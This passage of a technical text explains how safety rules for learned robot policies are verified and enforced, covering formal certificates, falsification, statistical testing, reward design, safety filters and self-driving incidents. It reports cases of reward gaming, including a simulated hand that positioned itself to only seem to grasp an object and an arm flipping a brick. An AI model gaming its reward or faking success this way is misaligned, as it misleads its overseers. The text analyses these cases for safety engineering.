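For a real robot, the function usually has to depend on more variables than the rule mentions. The hospital robot needs 0.3 m to stop from 1 m/s. At full speed and 0.6 m from a stationary patient, it still satisfies the 0.5 m rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. A valid B must therefore be positive in that state, so it has to depend on speed as well as distance.

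Finding such a function by hand is difficult for a complicated robot, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as B, penalising it wherever it breaks one of the conditions on recorded or simulated runs. According to Manganaris and colleagues, this does not guarantee a valid certificate, because the network may be unable to represent one or may break a condition in states the runs did not visit. Some methods therefore alternate between training and checking. A solver searches all the states for one where a condition fails, the program adds that state to the training data, and the process repeats until the solver proves that none remain.

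Certificates apply to only a few kinds of rule. Barrier functions prove that a robot stays within a safe region. *Lyapunov functions*, whose value falls steadily towards zero along every run, prove that it eventually settles near a target. Researchers have extended barrier functions to some STL rules with deadlines by letting B change over time, but the method is still poorly suited to a rule about the order in which a robot visits five rooms.

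### Searching for a violation

Falsification is a search for one run that breaks the rule. It needs a simulator, or a robot that engineers can test safely, but not the network's weights.

1. Engineers choose what can vary between scenarios, such as a visitor's walking speed, and set a range for each quantity.
2. The program runs a scenario and computes the robustness of the trace.
3. An optimiser uses the results so far to choose a scenario that is likely to have lower robustness.
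4. The search ends when the robustness is negative or the time for testing runs out.

Suppose the hospital robot brakes when a visitor is 1.6 m away. It travels another 0.3 m in the half second it takes to stop, while she walks towards it. The table shows the robustness of the 0.5 m rule until the robot stops.

| Visitor's speed | Distance when the robot stops | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.05 m | 0.55 m |
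| 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m | 0.3 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.55 m | 0.05 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.3 m | −0.2 m |

The first three runs pass, so pass/fail results alone would give no basis for choosing one speed over another. The falling robustness directs the search towards faster visitors, and it finds the violation on the fourth run. The search could not have found the violation if the engineers had limited the range to 1.6 m/s, the walking speed assumed in the standard for collaborative robots.

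In the pedestrian tests described earlier, Bennaceur and colleagues varied the scene in front of the car. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) varies the mistakes of the perception system instead. It looks for the detection errors that would cause a collision, without having to find the images that produce them. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method for self-driving cars that alternates between finding perception errors that would make the car break the rule and checking whether the network actually makes them.

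Robustness is a poor guide when behaviour changes suddenly. If a visitor's coat gets gradually darker, the robot may keep the same distance from her until the detector misses her altogether. The scores are the same up to that point, so they give the optimiser no indication that a darker coat is worse. "Always" also scores a run only by its worst moment, so changes at other moments don't affect the score. Some alternative measures replace the minimum with a kind of average over the whole run. The resulting score is easier to optimise, but it is no longer a distance in metres that a safety officer can interpret.

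When an optimiser searches a simulator for violations, any violation it finds is conclusive for that simulator, and engineers can replay it and try it on the robot. A search that finds none proves very little, because the optimiser may have missed the scenarios that matter. Engineers also cannot estimate the violation rate in ordinary use from the number of passes, because the scenarios tested are not a random sample of ordinary use.

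### Estimating how often the rule fails

To estimate a violation rate, engineers draw test scenarios at random from the conditions in which the robot will work. As with hazards missing from demonstrations, the chance that N independent runs contain no violation is (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the true violation rate. For ε = 0.001 and N = 3,000, this is

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

After 3,000 runs without a violation, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.001. A single violation in the same number of runs would raise the limit to about 0.0016. The hospital group in the earlier example makes 200 runs a day, so a rate of 0.001 would allow one violation every five days on average. The group may accept that if a violation means passing someone at 0.45 m, but if it means hitting a patient, the group will need far more runs or a different kind of evidence.

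Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, used this calculation to check a learned policy for a small wheeled robot whose path was crossed by another robot. The policy had to evade by turning in a prescribed direction whenever the other robot was ahead and the two were predicted to come within 0.4 m of each other in the next second. They chose this rule partly because methods such as barrier functions can keep robots apart but cannot easily require a particular manoeuvre.

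They started with a hand-designed controller and tested it with small random changes to its commands. They then trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to choose changes within the same limits so that the robot reached its goal faster. The trained policy satisfied the rule in all 50 simulated test runs. This gives 92.3% confidence that it does so in at least 95% of runs, since 0.95^50 ≈ 0.077.

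This guarantee still allows a violation in one run out of 20. The learned policy also had little room to act dangerously, because it could change the controller's speed by at most 0.002 m/s and its turning rate by at most 0.01 radians per second. The experiment shows that the method works, but not that a policy trained with fewer restrictions would be equally safe.

Their lowest score, 0.221 for the learned policy, is also not a safety margin. They defined robustness as −1 for any run that broke the rule, and otherwise as a measure of how quickly the robot approached its goal. A run in which the robot barely obeyed the rule could therefore score higher than a more cautious one. The statistics only require a score that is negative exactly when the rule is broken, but readers should check how a paper defines robustness before they interpret it as a safety margin.

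*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee about the next run instead of the long-run rate. Suppose engineers record the robustness of 99 runs and the lowest value is 0.08 m. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the next run scores below 0.08 m is at most 1%. This holds for any policy and any distribution of scores, so engineers don't need to model either. Wang and colleagues used a formula of the same form to decide which translations to release.

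The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. They may have recorded a lucky set, in which case the true chance for this policy is higher. By the earlier formula, 99 runs without a violation give only 63% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1%. Engineers would need 299 such runs for 95% confidence.

Both methods apply only to the distribution the test runs came from. Tests with visitors who walk in straight lines provide no guarantee for children who run and turn. Krasowski and colleagues also assume that the distribution does not change over time, but a robot can change it. Once visitors learn that the robot always gives way, more of them may step out in front of it.

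When violations are rare, engineers can learn more from each run by using its score as well as its pass/fail verdict, since several narrow passes suggest that a violation is close. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) takes this approach, using robustness as the score.

### A regulator who can see only the traces

*SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for regulators who have no access to a manufacturer's network. The regulator writes safety rules in ordinary language and translates them into STL. A program checks 100 recorded runs of the policy against each rule, and the regulator sends the results to the designers, who change the reward function and retrain the policy. The cycle repeats until enough runs comply.

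The results include the share of runs that satisfy each rule and two summaries of robustness. The Total Robustness Value (TRV) is the sum of the robustness scores over all runs. The Largest Robustness Value (LRV) is, despite its name, the lowest score of any run.

Sanano and colleagues tried one round of retraining on a car in the video game *Mario Kart* and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that drives to a goal among obstacles. The table shows the results before and after retraining.

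| Rule | Runs that complied | TRV | LRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below the speed limit | 30% → 83% | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
| Car: return to the track within 60 steps of leaving it | 8% → 99% | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| Car: finish a lap within 1,100 steps | 86% → 100% | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |
| Robot: stop turning sharply within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −1.43 → −0.45 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −39.6 → −13.87 | −1.65 → −0.88 |
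| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | 2.05 → 10.09 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

All six improvements in compliance were statistically significant, but for three of the rules the worst violation was as bad as before. The track rule is the clearest case. Its total of 80 is what one would get if 99 runs scored 1 each and one run scored −19, so retraining fixed nearly all the runs but left one as bad as any in the original policy. Someone who looked only at the positive total might miss that run.

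Summary scores can also hide failures, as they did for the lap rule. Before retraining, 14 runs failed to finish in time, but the lowest score was 0, which by the paper's definition means that a run exactly satisfies the rule. The program probably scored "finished" as 1 and "not finished" as 0, so failures did not receive negative scores.

It is also unclear how much of the robot's improvement came from the regulator's feedback rather than from extra training. Sanano and colleagues deliberately started with a poor policy, trained for only 500 episodes, and then trained it for a few hundred more with the new reward. They did not train another copy for the same time with the old reward. In the game, every run started in the same situation on the same track, so the 100 runs differed only through the policy's randomness. Even for the lap rule, which the policy satisfied in every run, the results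 show only that the failure rate on that track is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

Testing successive policies until one passes weakens the evidence that a pass provides. A policy that breaks a rule in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a violation. If designers submitted ten such policies in turn, the chance that at least one would pass is about 39%. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring more runs at each attempt.

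The procedure has no formal way to rank the rules, and Sanano and colleagues leave weighting or ranking conflicting rules to future work. When the speed limit conflicted with the reward for fast laps, the regulators advised putting safety first, and the designers reduced the weight of lap time. Sanano and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may not suit rules about situations that rarely or never occur in the recorded runs, since a high compliance rate for these rules may consist mostly of vacuous passes.

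The rules also leave specification gaps. A car can satisfy the track rule indefinitely by repeatedly driving on the grass for 59 steps and then briefly touching the track. None of the robot's three rules forbids touching an obstacle, although a collision that ended the run would make the robot miss its goal.

After the simulations, the team ran the robot's original and retrained policies in a real enclosure 2.5 m square, at half speed. The original often failed to reach the goal. The retrained policy succeeded but turned more often than in simulation, although one of the rules was meant to reduce sharp turns.

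### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in how much they prove, in the size of system they can handle and in the rules they can check.

| Method | What a pass establishes | Scale | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | Every run from the starting set complies in the model, for the period analysed | Mostly small networks and simulated vehicles with few state variables | Mainly reaching one region while avoiding another; some versions accept wider STL rules |
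| Certificate functions | Every run complies in the model for all time, if the conditions hold in every state | Larger systems than reachable sets | Staying in a safe region, or settling near a target |
| Falsification | Nothing certain; a failure gives a concrete example | Any policy that engineers can simulate or test | Any rule with a robustness score |
| Statistical tests | The violation rate is probably below a stated limit for the tested distribution | Any policy that engineers can run often enough | Any rule that a program can evaluate on a finite trace |

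Manganaris and colleagues identify a general trade-off between the rules that a verification method can handle and the size of system it can analyse. Older methods that divide the world into a finite number of states can check any LTL formula, including "keep visiting both wards forever". However, the number of states grows too quickly for most robots, and a finite division seldom represents continuous motion accurately. Certificates scale better but can handle few kinds of rule. Sanano and colleagues argue that even certificates do not scale to large networks and work poorly in unknown real-world conditions. The two assessments are compatible, since a method can scale better than its rivals and still be far from able to handle the networks that robots now use.

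An engineer could use different methods to check the hospital robot's different requirements. If a small, separate controller handles braking, she might use reachable sets or a barrier function to prove that the robot stops in time for people walking at up to 1.6 m/s. She could use falsification to search for corners and crowds that cause failures, and random test runs to estimate how often the robot misses its ten-minute deadline. Falsification runs should not count towards that estimate, because they over-represent difficult situations.

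### Large vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into motor commands. Such models often have billions of parameters, about a million times as many as the underwater vehicle's policy. Manganaris and colleagues report that many current verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple activation functions. Modern policies increasingly use transformers, the architecture behind language models, or diffusion models, which generate a movement by gradually removing noise. Researchers have begun to apply reachability analysis to these architectures, but Manganaris and colleagues still describe the size and complexity of policies as a bottleneck.

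Faster tools would solve only part of the problem. The underwater vehicle's policy took two numbers as input, and Lu and colleagues had an equation that gave both for any position. A vision-language-action model receives hundreds of thousands of pixel values. To prove that the robot always stays at least half a metre from people, an engineer would need a mathematical description of every image the camera might record when a person is nearby, including a visitor in a dark coat, a patient under a blanket and a reflection in a glass door. Nobody has a complete description, and a proof based on an incomplete one would cover only the images it describes.

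Evaluators can still treat the whole model as a black box and check its traces, as in the house-search experiment described at the beginning. Falsification and statistical tests also apply, because neither depends on the number of parameters. But the runs take time. If each run takes five minutes, 3,000 runs take 250 hours on a physical robot, and engineers have to repeat the tests whenever further training changes the model. A simulator is faster, but the resulting limit on the violation rate then applies only to the simulated people and corridors.

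Instructions also make the distribution harder to define, because the hospital would have to sample what staff might say to the robot as well as where people might stand. Thousands of runs with the instruction "take this to the ward" would provide no evidence about how the robot responds to "wait somewhere out of the way", which might send it to the recess in front of the fire door.

Another option is to verify only a smaller component that can override the large model, such as a safety filter. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified component that supervises an otherwise unverified robot. Its developers tested it in a nuclear inspection scenario on one requirement, that the robot stop when it gets too close to an obstacle. They caution that a full safety argument would also have to define which states are safe and how the robot recovers, and that their approach gives no guarantee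 for the whole system.

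## Enforcing rules in training and during operation

Verification can show that a policy breaks a rule, but it doesn't make the policy follow the rule. Engineers can reward the policy for following the rule during training. They can also add a component that blocks forbidden actions while the robot runs, without changing the policy.

### Turning a formula into a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to collect as much reward as possible, so engineers have to convert the formula into numbers. For LTL they usually build an *automaton*, a machine with a fixed set of states that tracks how much of the formula a run has completed. Suppose the hospital robot must visit the pharmacy and then the ward, and never enter the scanner room:

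F (pharmacy and F ward) and G not scanner_room

| State | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing collected yet | Reaching the pharmacy leads to state 1 |
| 1 | Medicines collected | Reaching the ward leads to state 2 |
| 2 | Delivery complete | Only entering the scanner room |
| Failed | Rule broken | Nothing |

If the robot enters the scanner room, the automaton moves to "failed" from any other state. The robot earns a reward each time the automaton moves from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2. The automaton leaves state 0 only once, so repeated visits to the pharmacy earn nothing. If engineers rewarded every visit instead, the robot could earn more by going in and out of the door than by delivering anything. The policy has to receive the automaton's state along with the robot's sensor readings, because at the same spot in the corridor the robot must turn left before visiting the pharmacy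 and right afterwards.

Most methods train a policy for one fixed formula. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods that aim to handle formulas absent from training. One of them, LTL2Action, rewrites the formula during the run. Once the robot has been to the pharmacy, "F (pharmacy and F ward)" becomes "F ward", and the policy acts on the remaining formula. The benchmark reads the truth of each predicate from the simulator's state, so missed detections never occur.

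For STL, a run's robustness can serve as the reward. An "always" rule then gives the policy little guidance outside the worst moment, so developers often use the smoother scores mentioned earlier or add rewards during the run.

### What learning cannot guarantee

Suppose a robot can follow either of two routes forever. The left route is safe, while each step on the right route has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule "G safe". Over an endless run, the left route satisfies the rule with probability 1 and the right route with probability 0, because a violation will eventually occur. A learner that tries each route for 1,000 steps will almost certainly see no difference, since the right route has a 99.9% chance of producing no violation in that time. More trials would reveal this hazard, but a one-in-a-billion hazard would still go undetected. At ten steps a second, the one-in-a-million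 hazard would occur about once every 28 hours.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for safety rules of this kind, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every environment after a number of trials fixed in advance. They also show that certain kinds of translation from LTL into rewards cannot exist if the environment's probabilities are unknown. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show that the guarantee is possible for exactly those formulas whose truth is settled after a fixed number of steps, such as "reach the ward within 600 steps".

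Despite these theorems, a policy can learn to obey "always" rules well in practice. Engineers can also require safety only for a fixed period, such as an eight-hour shift, although a rare hazard still takes many trials to find. Discounting, in which later rewards count for less, makes the problem tractable by changing the objective. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a violation 1,000 steps away counts about 0.00004 times as much as an immediate one, so a policy may accept it for a slightly quicker start.

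### Why training can make a gap worse

An untrained robot may occasionally act in ways that fall in the specification gap, and training can make it do so every time, as with the hypothetical hospital robot that learned to wait in quiet places.

Suppose engineers reward that robot overnight for the robustness of its 0.5 m rule, and it has three places to wait.

| Waiting place | Usual distance to the nearest person | Reward |
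|---|---|---|
| Ward lobby | 1.5 m | 1.0 |
| Charging bay | 3 m | 2.5 |
| Recess in front of the fire door | 6 m | 5.5 |

All three places satisfy the rule. Before training, the robot might choose each on a third of nights. A policy that maximises the reward waits in front of the fire door every night. The formula and the gap are unchanged, but the share of nights that fall inside the gap has tripled. Engineers could cap the reward at a margin of 0.5 m, which would make the three places equal. Some other part of the reward, such as a small penalty for using the battery, would then determine the choice, and it might also favour the recess.

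The best-known robot examples date from 2017, and both come from simulation. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained an arm to stack one toy brick on another. Part of the reward was for the height of the first brick's bottom face. This predicate measured the wrong thing, and the arm learned to raise that face by turning the brick upside down instead of stacking it. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* describes a robot hand trained on people's judgements of video clips. The clips gave the evaluators an incomplete view, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

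*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that, without any training, re-ranks the actions proposed by a large robot model by adding a predicted safety margin to the model's own score for each action. In six settings with simulated household tasks, this reduced the safety cost, a running total of unsafe events, by 36% to 88%. The success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points, and episodes became shorter. In one search for an apple, the unmodified model failed with a safety cost of 23. With re-ranking, the episode ended early with a safety cost of 3, while a different method found the apple with a safety cost of 11.

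A robot that gives up causes no further harm, so a cumulative cost rewards giving up. This explains only part of the reduction, because the cost per step also fell by about 73% in the setting with the highest cost. Even so, someone who looked only at the safety score would have preferred the robot that abandoned the apple.

### Refining rules that a robot fails to learn

A rule may be correct and still give a learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) presents AutoSpec, which rewrites such rules automatically. It works on tasks of the form "reach this region while staying inside that one", combined in sequence or as alternatives. When a policy fails too often at one stage, AutoSpec samples the policy's runs and tries up to four kinds of change, checking each by training again. The table shows tests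 in simulated rooms, each built around one fault.

| Fault | AutoSpec's change | Runs that satisfied the task |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Shrink the goal to the part around states the robot reached | 15% → 85% |
| The shortest route has a dangerous narrow passage | Add the places where runs failed to the forbidden area | 30% → 75% |
| The route is too long to learn in one piece | Add a waypoint from the middle of successful runs | 20% → 90% |
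| Some starting positions lead to failure | Separate them from those that lead to success | 40% → 80% |

The fourth kind of change, a detour through another known region, helped when the direct path was blocked and no run had succeeded. On a harder task with 100 rooms, satisfaction rose from near zero to about 60%. In randomly generated versions, it rose from about 20% to 60%, and the extra training increased the running time from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. A different learning algorithm spread its exploration too thinly and had no successful runs on parts of the 100-room task, so AutoSpec could not refine those parts.

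Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trace that satisfies the refined rule also satisfies the original. The new L therefore lies inside the old one, so the specification gap cannot grow. But AutoSpec removes traces because the robot fails at them, without information about which traces people reject. Suppose the original task is "park anywhere in the corridor", and the robot often gets stuck near the lift but always succeeds in front of the fire door. AutoSpec could then cut the area near the lift from the goal and keep the area in front of the fire door. The robot would satisfy the written rule more often, but a larger share of runs would end with it blocking the exit. Over-restriction would also grow if the area near the lift was a good place to park.

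### Monitors and safety filters

Engineers who cannot retrain a policy, or don't trust the result, can enforce rules while the robot runs. The simplest tool is a *runtime monitor*, which evaluates the formula on the trace so far and returns "violated", "satisfied" or "undecided". For "reach the ward within 600 seconds", it returns "undecided" until the robot arrives or the time runs out. For "always stay 0.5 m from people", it can return "violated" but never "satisfied" while the robot is still running.

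By the time a monitor measures a distance of 0.4 m, the robot has already broken the rule. A *safety filter* therefore acts on a prediction. A typical filter uses a barrier function B, which is zero or negative in safe states, and repeats four steps.

1. It takes the policy's proposed action and predicts the next state, x′.
2. If B(x′) ≤ 0, the robot carries out the action.
3. Otherwise, the filter looks for the closest action to the proposed one that keeps B at or below zero.
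4. If it finds none, it switches to a fallback, such as stopping.

*Control barrier functions* apply the same idea to continuous motion. Instead of waiting until B reaches zero, the filter limits how fast B may rise towards it. If u is the command and u_p is the policy's command, the filter chooses u to

minimise |u − u_p|² subject to dB/dt ≤ −αB

where α is a positive number that sets how abruptly the filter intervenes. For the corridor robot, take B = 0.6 − d and α = 0.5 per second, and let v be the robot's speed towards a visitor who is walking towards it at speed w. B then rises at v + w, and the condition becomes

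v + w ≤ 0.5 (d − 0.6)

If the visitor is standing still 2 m away and the policy asks for 1 m/s, the filter reduces this to 0.7 m/s. At 1 m, the limit is 0.2 m/s. If she is 2 m away and walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, v has to be −0.3 m/s or less, so the robot must back away. If a trolley is blocking the way behind it, no speed meets the condition. Even with a clear corridor, a robot that can reverse at no more than 0.5 m/s runs out of permitted speeds once she is within 1.6 m. (The calculation is generous, since it lets the robot change speed instantly.)

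Checking every action takes computing time, which matters if the check is complicated. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this time in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Before deployment, they use verification tools to divide the policy's possible inputs into regions where it is safe and regions where it may not be. They store a compact description of the second group, and during operation the filter, or shield, switches on only for inputs in those regions. The regions are specific to the policy, so engineers have to repeat the analysis whenever further training changes the network.

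### Constraining the output of a large robot model

Large robot models are usually too big to verify, but many choose each action by assigning a probability to every option in a short list, such as "move ahead" or "rotate left". A program can change those probabilities before the robot acts. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) does this for rules in STL. For each option, it predicts the robot's next position with a simple model of a wheeled robot, then evaluates the rule on the trace so far plus that position.

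The *hard* version gives zero probability to any option that would break the rule. The *soft* version adds β·exp(αr) to each option's score, where r is the predicted robustness and α and β set the strength of the effect. This makes the robot more likely to choose safer options, but it can still choose any option. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this helps when the prediction is slightly wrong and the hard version would rule out a harmless action.

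They tested three navigation models in simulated homes. The rules were to stay out of certain areas, to avoid one area until the robot had visited another, and never to return to an area after leaving it. The second rule allows the robot to avoid the area for ever, so the problem with "until" described earlier does not arise. For comparison, they tested a conventional filter that replaces a forbidden action with a fixed harmless one, such as turning on the spot. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and rule, each tested in 200 episodes.

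| Method | Episodes that obeyed the rule | Episodes that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Conventional filter | 100% | 71.3% |
| SafeDec, hard version | 100% | 73.9% |
| SafeDec, soft version | 91.6% | 78.4% |

The hard version kept slightly more of the models' success than the conventional filter, because it lets the model take its next-preferred action instead of a fixed one. The soft version recovered more than half of the lost success, but about one episode in twelve still violated the rule. Checking the rule added about 0.00001 seconds per step, which is negligible for a robot that makes a few decisions a second.

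The perfect scores depend on the simulation. Zero violations in 200 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. SafeDec also requires the robot's exact position and the coordinates of every forbidden area. When Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of 1 cm and 1 degree per step to the motion, compliance dropped only slightly. None of these tests represented a person stepping into the robot's path, which would cause a different kind of error.

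### Safe actions that lead to dead ends

A check that predicts only one step ahead suits rules such as "stay out of the bedroom", although a fast-moving robot may by then be unable to stop. It cannot enforce "reach the charger within 60 steps", because the robot doesn't break that rule until the last step, when it is too late to correct. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* describes a method that looks further ahead. Engineers first build a separate backup policy designed only to satisfy the rule. For each action the model might take, a program simulates taking that action and then following the backup policy to the end of the rule's time limit. It discards the action if the simulated run breaks the rule, and scales up the probabilities of those that remain. If the model gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and the program discards the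 first, the others become 75% and 25%.

The robot then always has a way to satisfy the rule, because it never takes an action after which the backup policy would fail. The proof assumes that the predicted motion is exact and that the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the starting position. In the house-search experiment, the unmodified models broke the rule in every episode, while the shaped models obeyed it in all 200 runs of each of the six combinations of model and backup policy. The reduction in task success varied widely.

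| Robot model | Unmodified | With backup policy A | With backup policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC learned only by imitating recorded routes, and it performed worst when the rule forced it off those routes. Backup policy B may have been more cautious and left the models fewer options. The method also assumes a static home with a known floor plan. In a hospital corridor, it would have to predict where people will walk.

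If the prediction is wrong, the robot may reach a state where every option fails the check. The program then switches to the backup policy, even though the simulation has predicted that this policy will also break the rule.

Nguyen and colleagues call an action a *safe dead end* if it passes the immediate safety check but leaves the robot's own policy no chance of finishing the task safely. The re-ranking program that gave up on the apple was their adaptation of SafeDec's soft version. Their alternative intervenes only when there are signs of trouble, such as the robot repeating an action that has already failed, and takes into account whether the robot is likely to make progress afterwards. It reduced the safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 points of the unmodified model's.

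They also let the program simulate four possible futures for each of up to three actions, once per episode, in a task where the robot had to find and fetch an object. The share of episodes that succeeded without an unsafe event rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, or four more episodes out of 172. Even with a robot model that its developers had trained for safety, about half of the successful episodes included an unsafe event.

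### A separate safety system

A filter inside the control software may fail along with that software. *Safe-ROS* therefore gives the job to a separate program. In its test on a four-wheeled inspection robot, "too close" to an obstacle meant within 5 cm, and the robot had to stop immediately. The safety program reads the laser scanner and sends a stop signal if the shortest reading is below the threshold. An intermediary program sits between the navigation software and the wheels:

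if stop_requested then send zero velocity, otherwise send the navigation command

The developers proved that, for the intermediary, a stop request always results in a command of zero velocity. They also proved that whenever the safety program believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped.

That second property is much weaker than the requirement. The verification tool cannot express "immediately", so the developers replaced it with "eventually", a limitation they acknowledge. The proof also concerns the program's beliefs, and the program records that the robot has stopped as soon as it issues the stop command, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed. The proof about the intermediary is similarly limited because it covers a model of the code, not the code on the robot. In the model, a stop remains in force until a message cancels it,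 but the developers describe a running system that resumes normal driving once it no longer receives stop signals.

In simulation, the safety program intervened so often that the developers had to adjust the navigation software. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. They don't report the number of trials, stopping distances or delays, which matter a good deal with a 5 cm threshold. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 5 cm in 0.1 seconds, the time a scanner running at ten sweeps a second takes to complete one sweep. A scanner also measures distance from itself, so the threshold matches the requirement only if the program allows for the distance from the scanner to the robot's edge.

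### Whether the policy still matters

A verified filter that checks every action keeps the robot within the filter's own rules, whatever the policy proposes, as long as the sensors, the prediction and the fallback all work as assumed. Under those conditions, nobody needs to understand the policy to enforce those rules.

Even with enforcement, much depends on the policy. The same enforcement method and backup policy lowered task success by 22.5 points for SPOC and 4.5 for FLaRe. Kapoor and colleagues also tested SafeDec's hard version with two models on a benchmark that measures unsafe contact with fragile and dangerous objects. This measure fell by 93%, from 0.205 to 0.015, for a model trained with safety penalties, but by only 40%, from 0.192 to 0.115, for FLaRe. The hard version blocks every action that it predicts will break a rule, so the remaining unsafe contact must come from wrong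 predictions or from harm that the formulas didn't cover. In both cases, the amount of harm depends partly on what the policy tends to do.

A filter that uses the same sensors as the policy is exposed to the same sensor failures. In *Safe-ROS*, the safety program and the navigation software share a laser scanner and a computer, though the developers intend a final version to separate them. If the hospital robot's detector misses the visitor in the dark coat, a filter that relies on that detector will let the robot pass her at full speed. A second scanner of a different type would help, unless it also misses people in dark coats.

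The fallback can be the weakest part of a filter. Stopping is safe for a delivery robot in an empty corridor, but if the dressing robot stops, a person leaning on it may fall, and a humanoid without power collapses. *Safe-ROS* cautions that stopping may not be safe if the robot halts near a hazard. At a nuclear site, someone might then have to enter a contaminated area to retrieve it. A filter needs a fallback for every state the robot can reach, but there may not be one for a robot caught between a trolley and an approaching visitor.

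A filter enforces only the rules that its designers gave it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues that a safe robot must not only keep within physical limits but also make decisions that suit the situation and behave as people intend and expect. A filter for the 0.5 m rule will let the hospital robot block the fire door, and can even cause it to do so. If visitors gather around the robot as it passes the door, the filter will stop it there until they leave.

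## Requirements that came to light after release

If visitors trap the robot against the fire door, the hospital will learn that it needs another rule. There is a good public record of this kind of learning for self-driving cars, because American authorities publish much of what they find. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a manufacturer to recall its vehicles. Cases involving Uber, Cruise and Waymo show that an incident may call for repairs other than a new rule.

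### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

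The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited for one second, a delay engineers had added before emergency manoeuvres so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. They relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over. At 39 mph, the speed at impact, a car covers about 17 m in a second. The operator had been looking at her phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash. The agency also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

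Uber knew before the accident that a car must not hit people, but its design relied on two false assumptions about the environment, that pedestrians cross at crosswalks and that the operator watches the road. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software detected Herzberg 88 m away and began braking four seconds before the original time of impact.

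The classifier was probably a learned model, as is usual in such cars. But engineers had chosen the delay and how the system treated earlier positions, so retraining the classifier would not have changed either.

### Pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

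Pulling over is a sensible rule after a minor collision, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. According to the recall report that Cruise filed the following month, the software was programmed to pull over after a side collision and had wrongly registered one. The predicate therefore had the wrong value, as the hospital robot's "person_within_2m" does when the detector misses a visitor. The rule also had a gap, because even after a real side collision, a car should not move if someone may be underneath it. Correctly identifying the direction of impact does not show whether anyone is there.

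Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after certain collisions instead of pulling over. The change makes blocked lanes more likely but reduces the risk of dragging someone. The cars used learned models to perceive people and vehicles, but the recall report describes pulling over as programmed behaviour.

The case also shows that revising a rule depends on honest reporting. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Anyone who read only those reports would have thought the car stopped after a collision that another driver started, and would have had no reason to question the pull-over rule. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

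### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Three days later, the company explained that a taxi sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it proceeds. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026) puts the number of halted taxis in the hundreds.

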